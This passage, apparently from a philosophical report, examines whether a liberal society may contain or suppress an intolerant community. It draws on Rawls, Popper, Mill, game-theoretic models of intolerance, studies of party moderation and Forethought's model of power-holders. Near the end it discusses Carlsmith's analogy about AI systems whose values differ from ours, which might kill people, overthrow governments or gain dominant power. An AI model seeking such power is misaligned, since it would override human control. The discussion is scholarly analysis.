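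Quong's view resembles Rawls's point that the sect cannot complain, but it goes further. Rawls still thinks that suppressing the sect without sufficient reason is unjust. For Quong, stopping the march would not violate the marchers' rights, and the remaining objections are mainly about the misuse of power. Those objections are weighty, but they lose force if a government can convince people that it will not misuse the power, which a government that wants to suppress someone will usually try to do.

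The comparison with theft is also doubtful. A thief takes somebody else's property, but it is not obvious what a marcher has taken. Hillel Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, argues that prohibiting unreasonable conduct is justified because the conduct violates people's independently established rights, not because it is unreasonable. On this view, anyone who wants to ban the march would first have to show that it violates somebody's rights. That seems safer, because it gives the government less room to ban conduct merely for the ideas behind it. Pennanen also reports other writers' worries that the definition of "unreasonable" may cover harmless customs and even major religions, and that groups that can talk only among themselves may become more extreme.

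On Quong's view, there is little reason to contain the adults in the community of 50,000, because it lives apart and threatens nobody. But the community preaches that other ways of life should end, and Quong would say that this preaching has no protected status. Its schools would be open to intervention even though Rawls's security condition is not met.

In *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) offer another account of containment, which they define as stopping views that conflict with basic liberal democratic values from gaining more influence. They would assign much of this task to ordinary citizens, political parties and city governments, match the response to the severity of the threat, and keep legal repression to a minimum. From here on, this report uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean limiting what a group can do to others while leaving its beliefs and internal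 life alone. Citizens are free to try to change a community's beliefs by arguing against its doctrine, but a government would need a much stronger justification to use the law for that purpose.

### Tolerating citizens who threaten stability

Quong treats a threat to stability as a reason for containment. Catriona McKinnon argues that some citizens who pose such a threat are the people a liberal state has to tolerate. In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, McKinnon (2013) replies to Peter Jones, who thinks an ideal liberal state does not tolerate anybody. Jones's state is neutral between its citizens. It does not oppose any of their ways of life, so it has nothing to put up with.

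McKinnon imagines a just country called Liberalia, where some men wear bowler hats for religious reasons. The "milliners" want the law to make every man wear one in public, as it did under an earlier regime, while the "secularists" want to ban the hats in public. Most citizens support equal freedom on principle and would still do so if they became strong enough to impose their own views. The milliners and secularists do not share that commitment. McKinnon argues that the state may legitimately oppose some of what these two groups do and could interfere, but should not, because the groups violate nobody's rights. She calls this "vertical" toleration because it runs from the state to its citizens.

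This seems right, and it fits Rawls's view of the sect better than Jones's picture does. A state can hardly be neutral about a campaign to abolish the freedoms it exists to protect. McKinnon's position is also compatible with the security condition, as long as "threat" means something different in each. The milliners may weaken the shared support Liberalia relies on without endangering its constitution. If they were about to seize the government, the reason for holding back would no longer apply, because they would be about to violate everyone's rights.

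### Intolerant societies abroad

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also asked whether liberal countries should tolerate illiberal ones. The book is part of a body of work that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, aims to imagine how a peaceful and tolerant international order might be possible. Rawls thinks liberal peoples should tolerate "decent" peoples, which have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights and consult their members, but do not treat all members as equals. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but allows people to practise other religions. "Outlaw states" are willing to use war to advance their interests, or violate human rights at home. Rawls says that other peoples have a right not to tolerate these states, but may go to war only in self-defence or, in grave cases, to stop serious abuses of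 human rights.

Many liberals object that this abandons people inside decent societies who want equal liberty. Rawls would not let a domestic government reserve its offices for one religion. He replies, in part, that liberal peoples should respect other societies that meet a minimum standard and leave them room to reform themselves.

The community of 50,000 does not fit either category well. Its internal life is no worse than Kazanistan's, and its members keep a right to leave that the surrounding state can enforce. Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that associations may have their own internal discipline so long as members have a real choice about whether to stay. But unlike a decent people, the community is not content to leave its neighbours alone. Its aims are closer to those of an outlaw state, though it has no army. On Rawls's domestic argument, the lack of an army matters a great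 deal because aims alone do not endanger a secure constitution.

### A case where Popper and Rawls disagree

Suppose 300 members leave the community of 50,000 and found a harsher branch. They forbid outside books as deceptive, teach their sons to answer unbelievers with their fists, and have beaten up several neighbours. They could not take over a country of 50 million people, and the police have no trouble arresting the attackers.

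The branch meets Popper's test for suppression, because it refuses argument, teaches violence and has begun to use it. Popper would therefore allow the society to suppress the branch's preaching as well as its attacks, although he might still ask whether that was wise. Rawls would have the society imprison the attackers and make the rest respect their neighbours' liberty. But he says there is no reason to deny freedom to the intolerant when the constitution is secure, so members who had attacked nobody could keep meeting and publishing.

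Rawls's answer is better here, because arrests are enough to protect the neighbours and a ban would punish people who had hurt no one. But his answer relies on an estimate of what the branch could do to the country, whereas neighbours can see Popper's warning signs for themselves. The estimate is easy to make for 300 people who fight with their fists. If the branch began doubling in size every year, Rawls would want citizens to act only on good evidence that liberty was in danger, and he does not say what rate of growth would be too fast.

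## Does intolerance grow or fade when it is tolerated?

Rawls expected freedom to soften a hostile sect, while Popper expected unlimited tolerance to let the intolerant destroy everyone else. Both attached conditions to their claims, so both could be right about some groups. They disagree about groups that are weak today and free to recruit. A society can safely wait if such groups usually soften, but waiting makes them harder to stop if they usually grow.

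The number of people who support a group, their beliefs, and their behavior can change separately, so the evidence is easy to misread. A party may give up violence but keep its aims, or lose half its voters while the rest become more extreme.

### A model of help and reputation

Researchers can't rerun a country's history to compare tolerating a movement with suppressing it, so some study simplified models of society instead. In *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014) asked when intolerance could spread from a few people through a tolerant population.

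In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model, people meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give the other a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c*. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the donor cannot expect the same person to return the favour. But everyone else sees what the donor does and judges the donor good or bad, and later donors use these reputations to decide whom to help. People copy behaviour that brings a higher payoff than their own. A donor who wants to help fails with probability *p*, which serves as a measure of poverty. Observers cannot tell such a failure from a refusal.

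Everyone also has one of two visible labels, such as a religion or a skin colour. A tolerant person ignores the labels. An intolerant person never helps anyone with the other label and judges them all to be bad. He also approves of people with his own label who refuse to help the other group, and condemns those who do help. "Tolerance" here means treating both groups alike, whether or not one objects to anyone. It is also conditional, because tolerant people can give someone a bad reputation for refusing to help, and then refuse to help him.

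An intolerant newcomer gives up nothing to help the other group but may receive less help himself. His behaviour spreads if he still ends up better off than the tolerant members of his own group. This can happen when help often fails, or when the recipient gains little compared with what the helper gives up. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta interpret both conditions as economic stress. Minorities are more vulnerable to the spread of intolerance among their members than majorities are.

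The outcome also depends on how people judge one another. The model allows 4,096 combinations of rules for helping and judging. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested the "leading eight", which earlier research had found especially good at sustaining cooperation. Intolerance can invade six of them, known as Groups I and II, if conditions are harsh enough. Free-riders, who never help, can invade the same six once *p* exceeds (*b* − *c*)/*b*. If help is worth twice its cost, this means more than half of all attempts to help would have to fail.

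Intolerance cannot invade a fully tolerant population that follows either of the other two strategies, which make up Group III. Under these, a person with a bad reputation can regain a good one only by helping someone with a good reputation. The other six strategies also let him regain it through how he treats someone else with a bad reputation. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta conclude that societies with stricter ethics resist intolerance better. The strict people in the model only withhold favours, so this conclusion is closer to Popper's idea that public opinion can keep intolerance in check, and is not a case for banning intolerant groups.

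### Why tolerance may not return

Suppose intolerance has taken over one of the two groups in a society that follows a Group I or II strategy. Tolerant newcomers can spread in that group only if it is a minority and the economy improves beyond the conditions that let intolerance in. If the intolerant group is the majority, intolerance can spread to the other group too, and after that no economic improvement will bring tolerance back.

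This follows from the rules of the model. In a fully divided society, a lone tolerant person gives something up to help the other side, whose members never help him and consider him bad whatever he does. His own side considers him bad for giving that help. He therefore gives up more than his neighbours and gets less in return.

An outside body could subsidise help between the groups. In the model, this can restore full tolerance, but only if the subsidy goes to both groups, and only for some combinations of poverty and group size. When the subsidy ends, intolerance can spread again.

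These results give Popper some support, since a tolerant society can pass a point from which it does not recover. They hardly test Rawls's prediction, because people in the model only copy successful behavior and cannot become loyal to a constitution that has treated them well. The calculations also show only whether intolerance can begin to spread, and it might stop at a small share of the group.

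### Inequality and a reluctant public

Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, made one group poorer than the other. Suppose help fails at rate *u* in group A and rate *v* in group B, *p* is now the average for the whole population, and A's share of the population is *y*. The model then measures inequality by the Gini coefficient:

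*G* = *y*(1 − *y*)(*v* − *u*)/(1 − *p*)

Inequality, *G*, is zero when both groups are equally poor. A population that resists intolerance when *G* is zero can become vulnerable as inequality rises, even if its total wealth stays the same. Making the threatened group richer can protect it, but may leave the other group poor enough for intolerance to spread there. In some conditions, redistribution works only if it comes before intolerance takes hold, and it never restores tolerance once both groups are intolerant. The model assumes redistribution is free, so these results are a best case.

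In both of these models, a person can lose standing by refusing to help. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) models a population of defenders of democratic institutions, disruptors who break democratic norms, and a public that excuses the disruptors but penalises the defenders for causing conflict. Anyone can switch to whichever behaviour is doing better. Defenders win if only they and the disruptors are present, but the public can prevent this. In one version of the model, once the defenders have made disruptors rare, people give up the burden of defending institutions and the disruptors return.

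In another version, the public also does well among disruptors. Let *d* be the defenders' advantage over disruptors, *k* the defenders' disadvantage among the public, and *r* the disruptors' advantage among the public. Defenders disappear once the public's own advantage among disruptors reaches

*d*/(1 + *k*/*r*)

If *k* and *r* are equal, the threshold is half of *d*, so defenders can disappear even though they do twice as well against disruptors as the public does.

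Topaz cites experiments in which taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 12 percentage points overall, but by only about 3.5 points in the contests most like real elections. Other studies have found that violent or highly disruptive protest can reduce support for a movement. Nobody has tested whether the people who excuse norm-breaking also punish those who confront it, as the model assumes. If they do, public opinion is a weaker safeguard than Popper hoped.

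### When tolerance means being open to influence

Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, simulated 100 people whose political positions lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Most start near the middle, and people meet others with similar views more often than those with different ones. If the other person's position is within a set distance, called "tolerance" or *T*, a person moves a quarter of the way towards it. If it is further than that, they move away by a quarter of the distance between them. With *T* at 0.15, someone at 0.4 moves to 0.425 after meeting a person at 0.5, but to 0.475 after meeting a person at 0.1.

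When *T* is 0.25 or less, the population splits into two extreme camps. Between 0.35 and 0.45, a moderate majority survives with small extreme groups on either side. These groups help hold the majority together by repelling people back towards the centre. At 0.55 or more, everyone converges on one position. The split can be slow to appear. With *T* at 0.25, about 80 moderates stay in the centre at first, and the extremists take roughly 70 years to wear them down, assuming each person has about one chance a day to interact.

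We can learn little from these thresholds about toleration in Popper's and Rawls's sense, which does not require anyone to move towards the view they tolerate. In the model, tolerating a view means being drawn to it, so high tolerance removes the diversity that toleration normally protects. With *T* at 0.3, frequent contact between people who disagree leads to extreme polarisation, while infrequent contact preserves a moderate majority. On these assumptions, it may help that the community of 50,000 lives mostly in its own towns. But the evidence that people recoil from opposing views is mixed. Researchers have found this reaction in the US Senate and on social media, but not always in discussion experiments.

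The convergence in this model depends partly on giving everyone the same tolerance. *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics* (Duggins, 2014) simulates people who differ in how intolerant, stubborn and conformist they are. In one experiment, a wide range of opinions lasted as long as the simulation ran, and extremists made up less than 5 per cent of the population. In a similar experiment with larger social networks, either everyone became moderate or the dominant extremist group took over.

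### Movements that entered politics

Political scientists have studied an idea close to Rawls's prediction, the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, which holds that groups become more moderate when they take part in pluralist politics. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler, 2011) reviews the research. The classic examples are European socialist and Catholic parties, which entered politics expecting quick gains and ended up compromising on their original aims. A later example is Egypt's Wasat Party, which former Muslim Brotherhood activists founded in 1996. According to Carrie Wickham, whose work Schwedler discusses, some of the party's leaders adopted positions for tactical reasons and came to hold them on principle, which is the kind of change Rawls hoped for.

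Schwedler also explains why such cases are hard to interpret. A party that obeys the rules may only be waiting for its chance. Few of the groups in these studies had ever tried to overthrow a government, and some of their leaders may have been moderate before they were allowed into politics. Foreign researchers tend to meet the more liberal members. In Turkey, exclusion even seems to have made Islamists more moderate, since they changed after the army had repeatedly intervened against them.

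Schwedler's *Faith in moderation* compared two Islamist parties that took part in elections. Jordan's Islamic Action Front became more moderate and Yemen's Islah did not, partly because the Jordanian party could justify its new practices in Islamic terms. The community of 50,000 might find it difficult to justify moderation in terms of its own doctrine, which makes ending other ways of life a duty.

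Inclusion does not always stop violence either. *Inclusion without moderation* (2018) describes religious groups that kept using violence after their parties entered politics. Shelef, in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel*, points out that the hypothesis usually assumes that a radical breakaway faction will stay marginal or will lead outsiders to support the moderates. The 300 people who left the community to found a harsher branch are a faction of this kind, and more members might join them if the community compromised with its neighbours.

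Radical right parties in Europe offer little support for Rawls's view. *Opposition to Government and Back* (Wagner, Schafer and Yavuz, 2025) analysed parliamentary speeches by 67 parties in eight countries. Far-right parties softened their language on immigration only slightly when they entered government, and hardened it again when they left. Mainstream parties, especially conservative ones, moved towards them. An earlier study, *Pariahs or partners?*, found that radical right parties did not become more moderate when other parties stopped shunning them, and that those that were shunned changed little. Both studies concern positions on immigration, and a party can want less immigration without wanting to deny anyone equal freedom.

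Left-wing populist parties have a better record of moderation. According to The Loop's *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?*, Podemos in Spain, Syriza in Greece and Die Linke in Germany moderated in some respects, though perhaps before they took office. By contrast, Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland became more radical in power, possibly because they governed almost alone. A party that doesn't have to bargain with coalition partners may be able to change the rules.

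Schwedler (2007), in *Democratization, Inclusion and the Moderation of Islamist Parties*, concluded that inclusion is much more likely than exclusion to produce a moderate political sphere overall, though it is unlikely to end all radicalism. This is a reasonable reading of the Middle Eastern cases, but it is a weaker claim than Rawls's prediction, which was about what happens to the sect itself. Across these cases, inclusion seems to change behaviour more reliably than belief, and mainly when a party still needs cooperation from others.

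### What repression does to support

Arenas (2021), in *Party Bans*, studied Spain's ban on Batasuna, a Basque separatist party linked to the armed group ETA. The party later had less support in municipalities where the ban had lasted longer, apparently because voters had got to know other parties. Arenas warns that governments could also use bans to weaken ordinary challengers. In *Explaining Citizen Attitudes to Strategies of Democratic Defense in Europe*, De Leeuw and Bourne found majority support for bans in surveys of 195,405 Europeans, so a public backlash may be less likely than critics expect. But the political scientist Johannes Gerschewski notes that there is remarkably little systematic evidence on whether bans strengthen democracy.

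Public support for a view can fall without anyone changing their mind. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority that chooses how much dissent to allow, how closely to watch people and how harshly to punish them. For any population in the model, there is a policy severe enough to silence everyone. But each person's wish to dissent is fixed, so their opinions stay the same when they fall silent. In real life, repression might change opinions in either direction, and the authority would have trouble finding out which.

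Including a party in parliament can make its supporters more open about backing it. *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (Valentim, 2021) found that radical right voters became more willing to admit how they had voted once their party had seats in parliament. In a summary for the LSE, Valentim estimates that for every ten people who had voted for the UK Independence Party, two more were willing to say so after it entered parliament in 2015. So when a movement seems to grow after inclusion, part of the growth may be people who no longer hide their support. Their openness could still help the movement recruit others.

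### The dispute over Weimar

The most famous evidence for Popper's warning is Germany's Weimar Republic, which he cited himself. *Political party bans* (Baraník, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, also uses Hitler's rise to illustrate how extremists can exploit political parties to subvert democracy.

But Weimar did not tolerate the Nazis consistently. After Hitler's failed coup in November 1923, the authorities banned the party and jailed him for about a year. Bavaria barred him from speaking in public until 1927, and Prussia until 1928. In April 1932 the national government banned the party's stormtroopers, but a new government lifted the ban two months later. One can blame the republic for being too lenient, or argue that these measures gave the Nazis publicity without stopping them, so we can't tell from Weimar what consistent toleration or suppression would have done.

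The economy mattered too. The Nazis made their electoral breakthrough in 1930, as the Depression took hold. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta cite interwar Germany as an example of the link between hardship and intolerance. But in their model intolerance emerges mainly within minorities, while in Germany many members of the majority turned against Jews, who were less than 1 per cent of the population.

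The Nazis came to power after their share of the vote had fallen by about four percentage points between July and November 1932. In January 1933, conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis, because they expected to control him. It was a disastrous attempt to moderate the Nazis by including them in government, and it gave a party with its own private army access to the police and emergency powers. Rawls's prediction does not apply to a movement that strong.

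Axelrod and colleagues ask whether Hitler's rise was a rare accident or the expected result of general processes. In their model, with *T* at 0.35, rare runs ended four times as polarised as typical ones. If history is at all like the model, this single case shows that a democracy can fail this way, but not how often to expect it.

### Independent members and slow change

Most of the evidence for moderation comes from movements whose members and supporters could make up their own minds. Leaders had to keep voters and find allies, and younger activists argued with older ones. Change was also slow. Schwedler finds Wickham's evidence convincing for two individual Islamists, whose views moderated over several decades.

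The models make similar assumptions. In the reputation models, a very large number of people judge one another independently, and new kinds of behaviour appear slowly enough for the population to settle before the next one arrives. In Duggins's simulations, diversity lasts because people differ and no single group reaches everybody. *Polarization by Design* (2025) drops the assumption that opinions form without central direction. In its simple two-period model, an elite that can pay to shift public opinion either leaves it alone or pushes it closer to an even split. If a few people can steer opinion on purpose, the speed at which earlier movements moderated is a poor guide to how quickly future ones will.

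The leaders of the community of 50,000 have some reason to compromise, because its members trade with outsiders and can leave. Over a generation or two, those compromises might change what the community believes. But the leaders face this pressure only because they need people who can refuse them. If they could carry out their plans without those people, they could keep the doctrine unchanged however many members left.

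## What the value of diversity justifies

The community of 50,000 lives by values that almost nobody else in its country shares. If diversity is a reason to tolerate unusual groups, it is a reason to tolerate this one, yet the community would end diversity if it could. Whether that defeats its claim to toleration depends on why its neighbours tolerate it. Cohen lists ten goods that philosophers have connected with toleration, including peace and religious salvation. Only some of these goods still count in favour of tolerating a group once it threatens everyone else.

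### Peace, conscience and respect

Some people tolerate their rivals to avoid war. Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a compromise between groups of roughly equal power. Such a compromise may not last, because the stronger side may see no reason to keep it once the balance shifts. Toleration that a ruler grants for the sake of order is no safer. The Edict of Nantes protected French Protestants from 1598 until Louis XIV revoked it in 1685.

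Peace is therefore a weak reason to tolerate a group that may soon be able to eliminate everyone else. If its neighbours expect to lose a war in ten years, they have a reason to fight now, while they can win. Peace also gives the group no reason to spare its neighbours once it can eliminate them.

The Christian argument from conscience holds that only sincere faith pleases God, and that force cannot produce it. Augustine accepted this at first but changed his mind when a schism threatened the church. He pointed to dissenters who had returned to the Catholic Church under pressure and now believed sincerely. If he was right about them, force can produce sincere faith, and the argument fails. Pierre Bayle saw this problem and argued in 1686 that reason shows everyone, including atheists, that persecution is wrong, and that religious claims cannot override this because they rest on faith. Locke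 thought the care of the soul was between each person and God, so it was not the state's business.

Bayle's and Locke's arguments still apply to a group that would eliminate everyone else, but they mainly protect what its members believe and how they worship. A government can break up the group's army without coercing its members' consciences, but it would be coercing them if it locked them up until they renounced their doctrine.

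Respect for persons protects ways of life as well as beliefs. One version of the argument holds that people need room to choose and revise their way of life because only a chosen life can be good. Forst doubts that this is true of everyone and worries that it could justify pushing traditional groups to become more independent-minded. He prefers a version that descends from Bayle, in which everyone has a "right to justification", meaning that any rule binding people must rest on reasons they could all accept as free and equal persons.

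The community's plan to end other ways of life fails this test, and Forst would tolerate only views and practices that do not violate the principle. But he also says that judging something intolerable does not settle what anyone may do about it. Even if the group is dangerous, respect for its members requires a government to justify to them how it treats them. It can justify stopping them from attacking others, since they would want the same protection from a stronger sect. Jailing an old man who has only ever prayed for victory would be much harder to justify.

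### Mill on the chance of being wrong

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people who silence an opinion may be mistaken about it. If they refuse it a hearing because they are sure it is false, they treat their certainty as absolute certainty. Mill considers the objection that governments also raise taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, and nobody tells them to stop. He answers that we are justified in acting on an opinion only if others have been free to refute it and have failed, so a government that forbids attempts to refute an opinion loses its grounds for confidence in it.

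Mill thinks the same argument protects opinions that a government considers dangerous. People can be as wrong about an opinion's danger as about its truth, and a banned group cannot argue that it is harmless. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he regards as one of the best rulers who ever lived. Marcus believed that reverence for the gods held society together and saw that Christians openly wanted to dissolve that bond, so he thought it his duty to suppress them. Mill thinks this was a tragic mistake. The case resembles the exception because Marcus sincerely believed that a sect threatened the order everyone depended on, although he was not defending equal liberty.

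Mill denies that truth always survives persecution. He says that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. In his view, truth's only advantage is that people tend to rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to crush it. This can take centuries, and it requires the persecutors to lose control eventually. Under value lock-in they never would, so a truth they had suppressed might stay lost. This is a strong reason to keep the community from gaining permanent control, but also a reason not to suppress it permanently.

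More often, Mill says, both sides of a dispute have part of the truth. He thought Rousseau's attack on civilisation contained more error than the opinions it challenged, but also the truths they lacked. The community of 50,000 could be similar. Suppose it also teaches that nobody should grow old alone, and its households routinely take in elderly neighbours. It could be right about that and completely wrong to believe it has a duty to end other ways of life.

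These arguments concern the expression of opinion, so they would not stop a government from keeping the community out of power. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses how to treat a whole illiberal community, using the example of the Mormons, who had settled in the desert after mobs drove them from their homes. He thought polygamy violated the principle of liberty, but he opposed any expedition to end it as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let unhappy members leave. He thought anyone who objected could send missionaries. The freedom to leave is also central to Chandran Kukathas's political theory. The community of 50,000 meets both of Mill's conditions today.

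Mill did not worry that such groups might win. He argued that a civilisation that had already defeated barbarism had no reason to fear its return, and that one that later succumbed to it must have become too degenerate to defend itself. This argument is much less convincing than the rest of his case, because a small enemy with better weapons can defeat a healthy society whose members are willing to defend it.

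### Diversity as a reason to tolerate

In a blog post, *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen on the benefits of moral diversity. One benefit is that people who care intensely about different things collectively achieve more, since some work on curing cancer while others help the homeless or protest against unjust governments. Another is that some people try out unusual moral ideas. Most of these are mistaken, but a few, such as early opposition to slavery, turn out to be advances.

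Schwitzgebel notes that this welcome does not extend to Nazis. That exclusion makes sense if we tolerate groups because they add to diversity. A group that would wipe out all the others would remove far more diversity than it adds, so the same reason counts in favour of stopping it. Respect for persons does not turn into a reason against tolerance in this way, because it does not depend on what a person's views contribute.

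Diversity might also be good in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, which summarises work by the philosopher William MacAskill with Christian Tarsney, compares two enormous populations of the same size. In one, people lead very good lives that differ in almost every way. In the other, everyone is an identical copy of the best-off person in the first. The varied population seems better, but nearly every theory of how to compare populations ranks the copies higher, because each copy is at least as well off as anyone in the varied population. The Saturation View avoids this ranking by giving each additional near-duplicate of an experience less value than the last.

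One reader objected that variety matters because it makes life better for the people who live with it, which would explain the intuition without treating variety as good in itself. Even if MacAskill is right, variety of experience is different from moral diversity. A single ruler who valued variety could fill the world with millions of kinds of happy life. The Saturation View therefore gives us a reason to avoid a monotonous future, but it doesn't directly support letting many value systems shape that future.

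### Forethought's model of moral diversity

Forethought's essay on moral diversity tries to estimate how many people should hold power if the aim is a nearly best possible future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* restates an earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach it. If so, it may matter a great deal whether anyone with power is aiming for that range.

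The essay's main model has three types of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas", a word borrowed from Buddhism, hold the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to realise them. Rivals also want vast resources, but for conflicting purposes. Easygoers, who are much more common, care mainly about our own part of the universe. In the model, all three bid for resources in space at an auction. Easygoers bid for what is nearby, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest in proportion to their numbers. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value, or none if there are no bodhisattvas.

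Suppose each power-holder has a probability *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* power-holders wants the distant resources is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. When somebody does want them, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected share of value is therefore

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ)

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, the expected share is about 1 per cent with 100 power-holders, about 43 per cent with 10,000, and 50 per cent with a million. Adding people raises the expected share as long as the group may contain no bodhisattvas or rivals. After that, it only makes the result less variable.

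Another version adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do this, and guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would do it. The table gives the expected share for four sets of rates.

| Power-holders | Bodhisattvas and rivals each 1 in 10,000 | Bodhisattvas and rivals each 1 in 1,000,000 | Bodhisattvas 1 in 10,000, rivals 1 in 100 | Bodhisattvas and rivals each 1 in 10,000, destroyers 1 in 1,000,000 |
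|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 43% | 1% | 18% |

The results depend heavily on rates that nobody has measured. The essay estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses: 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. If both bodhisattvas and rivals were 1 in 4, ten power-holders would be almost as good as a million.

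Two other considerations favour having more power-holders. First, many people may each care a little about the same good, such as reducing suffering, but much more about their own projects. Someone who values spending on the shared good only a thousandth as much as spending on his own project would still gain from a deal in which everyone contributes, provided at least 1,000 people join. Forethought guesses that the benefits of such deals keep growing up to about a million power-holders. Second, powerful people may think better about their values if equals disagree with them, since a lone dictator may hear only from people who are afraid to argue. Most of this second benefit comes from the first ten to a hundred power-holders.

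Overall, the essay estimates the best number is between 10,000 and a million. This estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it, and the kind of people who tend to seize it. For these and other reasons, the author guesses the true best number is higher.

The estimate also assumes that power-holders differ from one another as much as people chosen at random from the world's population. If all 50,000 members of the community took power together, their number would fall within the recommended range. But they share one doctrine, so in the model they are closer to a single power-holder than to 50,000. With one power-holder and the rates in the table's first column, the expected share of value is 0.01 per cent.

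A member of the community would not find this persuasive. In the essay, the correct values are the ones its author would endorse after reflection. The member believes he already knows the correct values, and that everyone in the community holds them while hardly anyone outside does. On those assumptions, the model implies that the community alone should be given power. Forethought's argument for diversity therefore works only for people who accept that they may be wrong, as Mill thought everyone should.

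### What suppression would remove

If the government suppressed the community, it would also remove a value system that might contain something true. The formula understates this loss because it treats people as random draws from the population. In a country where all 50 million people held some power, losing the community's 50,000 members would hardly change the result, even though they are the only ones who hold its doctrine.

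Forethought considers this kind of loss separately. A rare value system may need "champions" who develop the strongest case for it and present it to others, who might then recognise an insight they had missed. Forethought adds that some powerful people might be "superreflectors", who would use AI to examine every known value system and invent millions of new ones, and who could find the insight without champions. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so adding power-holders for this reason stops helping at about 10,000.

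Mill had a similar idea. He expected serious disagreement to decline as people learned more, and in *On Liberty* he wished that teachers would find a substitute for the lost opponents. But he thought it absurd to give up real opponents while they were still available. That seems right for the community too, since nobody knows how well an AI could reconstruct the point of a way of life from its books, and the community's care for the old may be easier to understand by living next door.

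The value of diversity therefore gives a government reason both to preserve the intolerant community and to stop it from ruling others. Containment can do both, but people without power may lack the means to develop their ideas, or may depend too much on the powerful to argue for them. If containment were certain to fail, the diversity argument would favour suppressing the community, because losing one value system is better than losing all the others. Respect for persons would still limit how the government could treat the community's members.

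### When a group wins lawfully

A group could also reduce diversity without attacking anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, distinguishes two fears about AI systems whose values differ from ours. One is that they will kill people, steal from them, or overthrow their governments. The other is that they will gain enough power for their values, instead of ours, to shape the future. He examines the second fear on its own by putting humans in the place of the AI.

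Carlsmith imagines a society much like ours with one extra group, the humans-who-like-paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and strictly law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They keep boxes of them in their garages, or in whole warehouses if they are rich. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what other people do in a sphere that is properly theirs. Liberal societies leave stamp collectors alone, and he sees no reason to treat this hobby differently.

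The group's members are more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and all their deals are voluntary and make other people richer too. The group's numbers, wealth and political influence grow by honest means until it is on course to have more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith asks us to suppose we know that the group will still respect everyone's basic rights. Other people will keep secure private domains that are very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

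The group in this story violates nobody's rights, yet a much narrower range of things happens in the universe. In Forethought's model, the paperclip-makers are rivals. If there were many power-holders, of whom 60 per cent were paperclip-makers and 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas could expect only about 0.02 per cent of the distant resources.

One answer is that the exception does not cover this group, because the group does not threaten toleration and, by the definition used so far, is not even an intolerant community. Steiner would prohibit conduct only when it violates people's rights, and this conduct does not. Rawls would restrict liberty only to preserve equal liberty, which everyone in the story still has. Carlsmith adds that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for coercion, the more coercion or uniformity we will get. He compares the dispute over distant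 galaxies to a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land. Each may try to get there first, but neither is defending itself against an invader. If one attacked the other to win the race, it would become the aggressor.

The other answer starts from how much would be lost. Carlsmith thinks that turning almost everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. Someone who values toleration because it sustains many ways of life may see little difference between one group conquering the future and buying it. If the outcome were irreversible, it would also be value lock-in, however fairly it came about. Carlsmith accepts that respect for law and property does not guarantee even a minimally good future, since all conscious beings could gradually lose their property through legal competition and die out.

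In practice, nobody could be sure that the paperclip-makers would keep respecting other people's rights. Once they had more power than everyone else combined, their neighbours would be free only because the paperclip-makers allowed it, much like French Protestants under the Edict of Nantes.

The first answer is better. If the exception covered lawful dominance, a majority could use it against any fast-growing religion it disliked, without showing that the religion had harmed anyone or meant to. The doubt about whether the group would stay peaceful concerns danger to other people's liberty, which the security condition already covers. Good evidence that the paperclip-makers planned to seize their neighbours' land could satisfy that condition.

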